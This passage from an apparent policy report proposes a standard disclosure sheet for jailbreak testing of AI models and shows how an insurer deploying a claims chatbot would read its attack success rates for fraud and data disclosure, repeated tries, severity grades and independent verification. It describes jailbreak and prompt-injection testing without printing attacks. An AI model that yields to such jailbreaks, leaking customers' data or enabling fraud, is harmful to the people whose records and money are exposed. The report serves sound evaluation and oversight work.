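| Expiry | 20 February 2027, or any material change to the model or safeguards | Everyone |
| Promise of notice | 14 days for planned changes, two working days for emergency changes and relevant jailbreaks | Everyone |

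A provider could fill in several of these fields truthfully and still mislead people. For the configuration, it should name the product that customers can buy and list every safeguard that was running. If it sells the model with and without a classifier, it should complete a sheet for each version. It should base the over-refusal figure on questions that resemble customers' real ones, because a filter that never blocks questions about the weather may still block many about car crashes.

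Reporting the worst open finding requires a shared severity scale, such as the Frontier Model Forum proposal that Ferreira reported. If the provider assigns the grade itself, it should say so on the sheet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting an independent expert hear appeals against a developer's grades, and publishing how often the developer overrules that expert. Customers would then notice a provider that graded everything "low".

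The sheet has no field for prompt injection. The provider should report it on a separate sheet that gives the tools, the type of document and what the attacker achieved.

### How the insurer would read it

The insurer should first compare the tested configuration with its own. The test used a short system prompt with no documents or tools, whereas the insurer's chatbot will have a long prompt, a policy library and access to claims. Larch 2's rates are therefore a starting point for the insurer's own tests. They are still far more relevant than a result about malware, because the laboratory tested the two kinds of misuse the insurer expects.

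The insurer should then look at how the rates change with the number of tries. The fraud rate is eight times as high after 100 tries as after one, so limiting repeated attempts would prevent many of those successes. The data rate rises only from 4% to 7%, so most of the data requests that succeed within 100 tries succeed on the first, and suspending persistent customers would help much less. The insurer could instead give the chatbot access only to the logged-in customer's claims, so that it has nobody else's data to reveal.

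If 300 customers a month each try once to get someone else's details, the insurer should expect about 12 disclosures a month at a 4% success rate. Given the confidence interval, there could be anywhere from 6 to 23. The judge also missed a tenth of known successes, so the true rate may be closer to 4.4%. Even the lowest of these figures is too high to connect the chatbot to everybody's medical records.

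At $200 an hour, the 31 hours of expert work would cost $6,200. An ordinary policyholder won't spend that much to exaggerate a claim for a dented door, but a gang planning dozens of false claims might. Together with the unfixed high-severity finding, this is a good reason to wait for the January fix before letting the chatbot approve any payments.

A rival model's sheet might give a one-try data rate of 2%, half as high, from a similar test with 200 requests. That is four successes against eight, and a gap at least that large would appear about three times in ten even if the two models were equally secure. The insurer would do better to choose between them on price, over-refusal and the promise of notice, or to ask for a larger test.

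The insurer should check for a new sheet on 20 February. If there isn't one, it should treat the model as untested and run its own checks.

### Existing proposals for standard reports

Several groups have designed standard reports for AI tests in general. The most ambitious is *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026). They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed people who use test results, and built a tool that collects published results into a common format. The tool covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It flags missing details, separates developers' results from those of outsiders, and has different views for researchers and policymakers.

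Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outsider reported comparable results, the outsiders provided 16.6% of these details and the developers none. 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in about half the cases. These figures cover all kinds of benchmarks, but there is little reason to expect jailbreak tests to be better documented.

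The tool from Reuel and colleagues looks for settings such as temperature and the prompt template. A jailbreak sheet also needs the number of tries, the safeguards that were running and the worst unfixed weakness. Reuel and colleagues accept incomplete cards because few people adopted earlier forms that had to be filled in by hand. A jailbreak sheet could accept gaps too, but the provider should have to mark them "not tested" so that customers notice.

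Other proposals add particular fields. *EvalCards* (2025) targets reports that omit what a test measures, which metric it uses or how the tester worded the prompts. *Audit Cards* (2025) focuses on an evaluation's circumstances, including the evaluator's resources and conflicts of interest, and suggests adding these to existing system cards. Deployers need that information to know whether an "expert attack" took a month or an afternoon, and who paid for it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to describe a test's context well enough for readers to judge how far its results apply elsewhere. The insurer, for example, needs to know that Larch 2 was tested without documents or tools.

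An international standard could eventually settle the format. MLCommons has worked with other experts on disclosure advice for a standard in preparation, ISO/IEC 42119-8. Manheim notes that the ISO standard for evaluating language models is still in development, and lists checklists that evaluators can use in the meantime. Manheim also warns that an evaluation designed for one audience may not help another much. For example, a standard written mainly for AI researchers could require pages of technical settings but omit over-refusal, which the insurer's customers would quickly notice.

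### Who could check the sheet

A deployer has little reason to trust a sheet that only the provider has checked. MLCommons argues that verification should rely on stored evidence and independent review, not on a developer's word alone. It keeps its prompts, responses, human labels and scores for authorised auditors, and a provider could do the same.

Several organisations already have some of the necessary skills. FAR.AI and MLCommons test many models. AI4I's AI Security Lab, led by Nicola Franco, ran automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and AI4I's *Jailbreaks and frontier models* (2026) describes this work as one of the first independent European studies of its kind. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could check the sheets of the largest developers. The EU's AI Office could compare a sheet with the evaluation results it can already request, although those results cover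 only systemic risks.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation in its AEF-1 standard. According to Transluce, the standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the weaknesses they find. Transluce acknowledges that a non-disclosure agreement may prevent an evaluator from following its own policy, so the sheet should mention any such agreement.

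Checking a sheet can take much less work than producing one. Suppose a provider reports a one-try rate of 4%, and a verifier runs 100 new requests of the same type. If the reported rate is right, the verifier has only about a 2% chance of seeing nine or more successes. If the true rate is 12%, the chance is about 86%. A small random check would therefore catch most gross understatements, though it couldn't distinguish 4% from 5%.

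The verifier needs new requests, the same configuration customers use, and an account the provider can't recognise. Otherwise the provider could switch on stricter safeguards during the check. The provider could still pay for the check, preferably through a common fund that assigns verifiers at random, so that no verifier depends on pleasing the company whose figures it checks.
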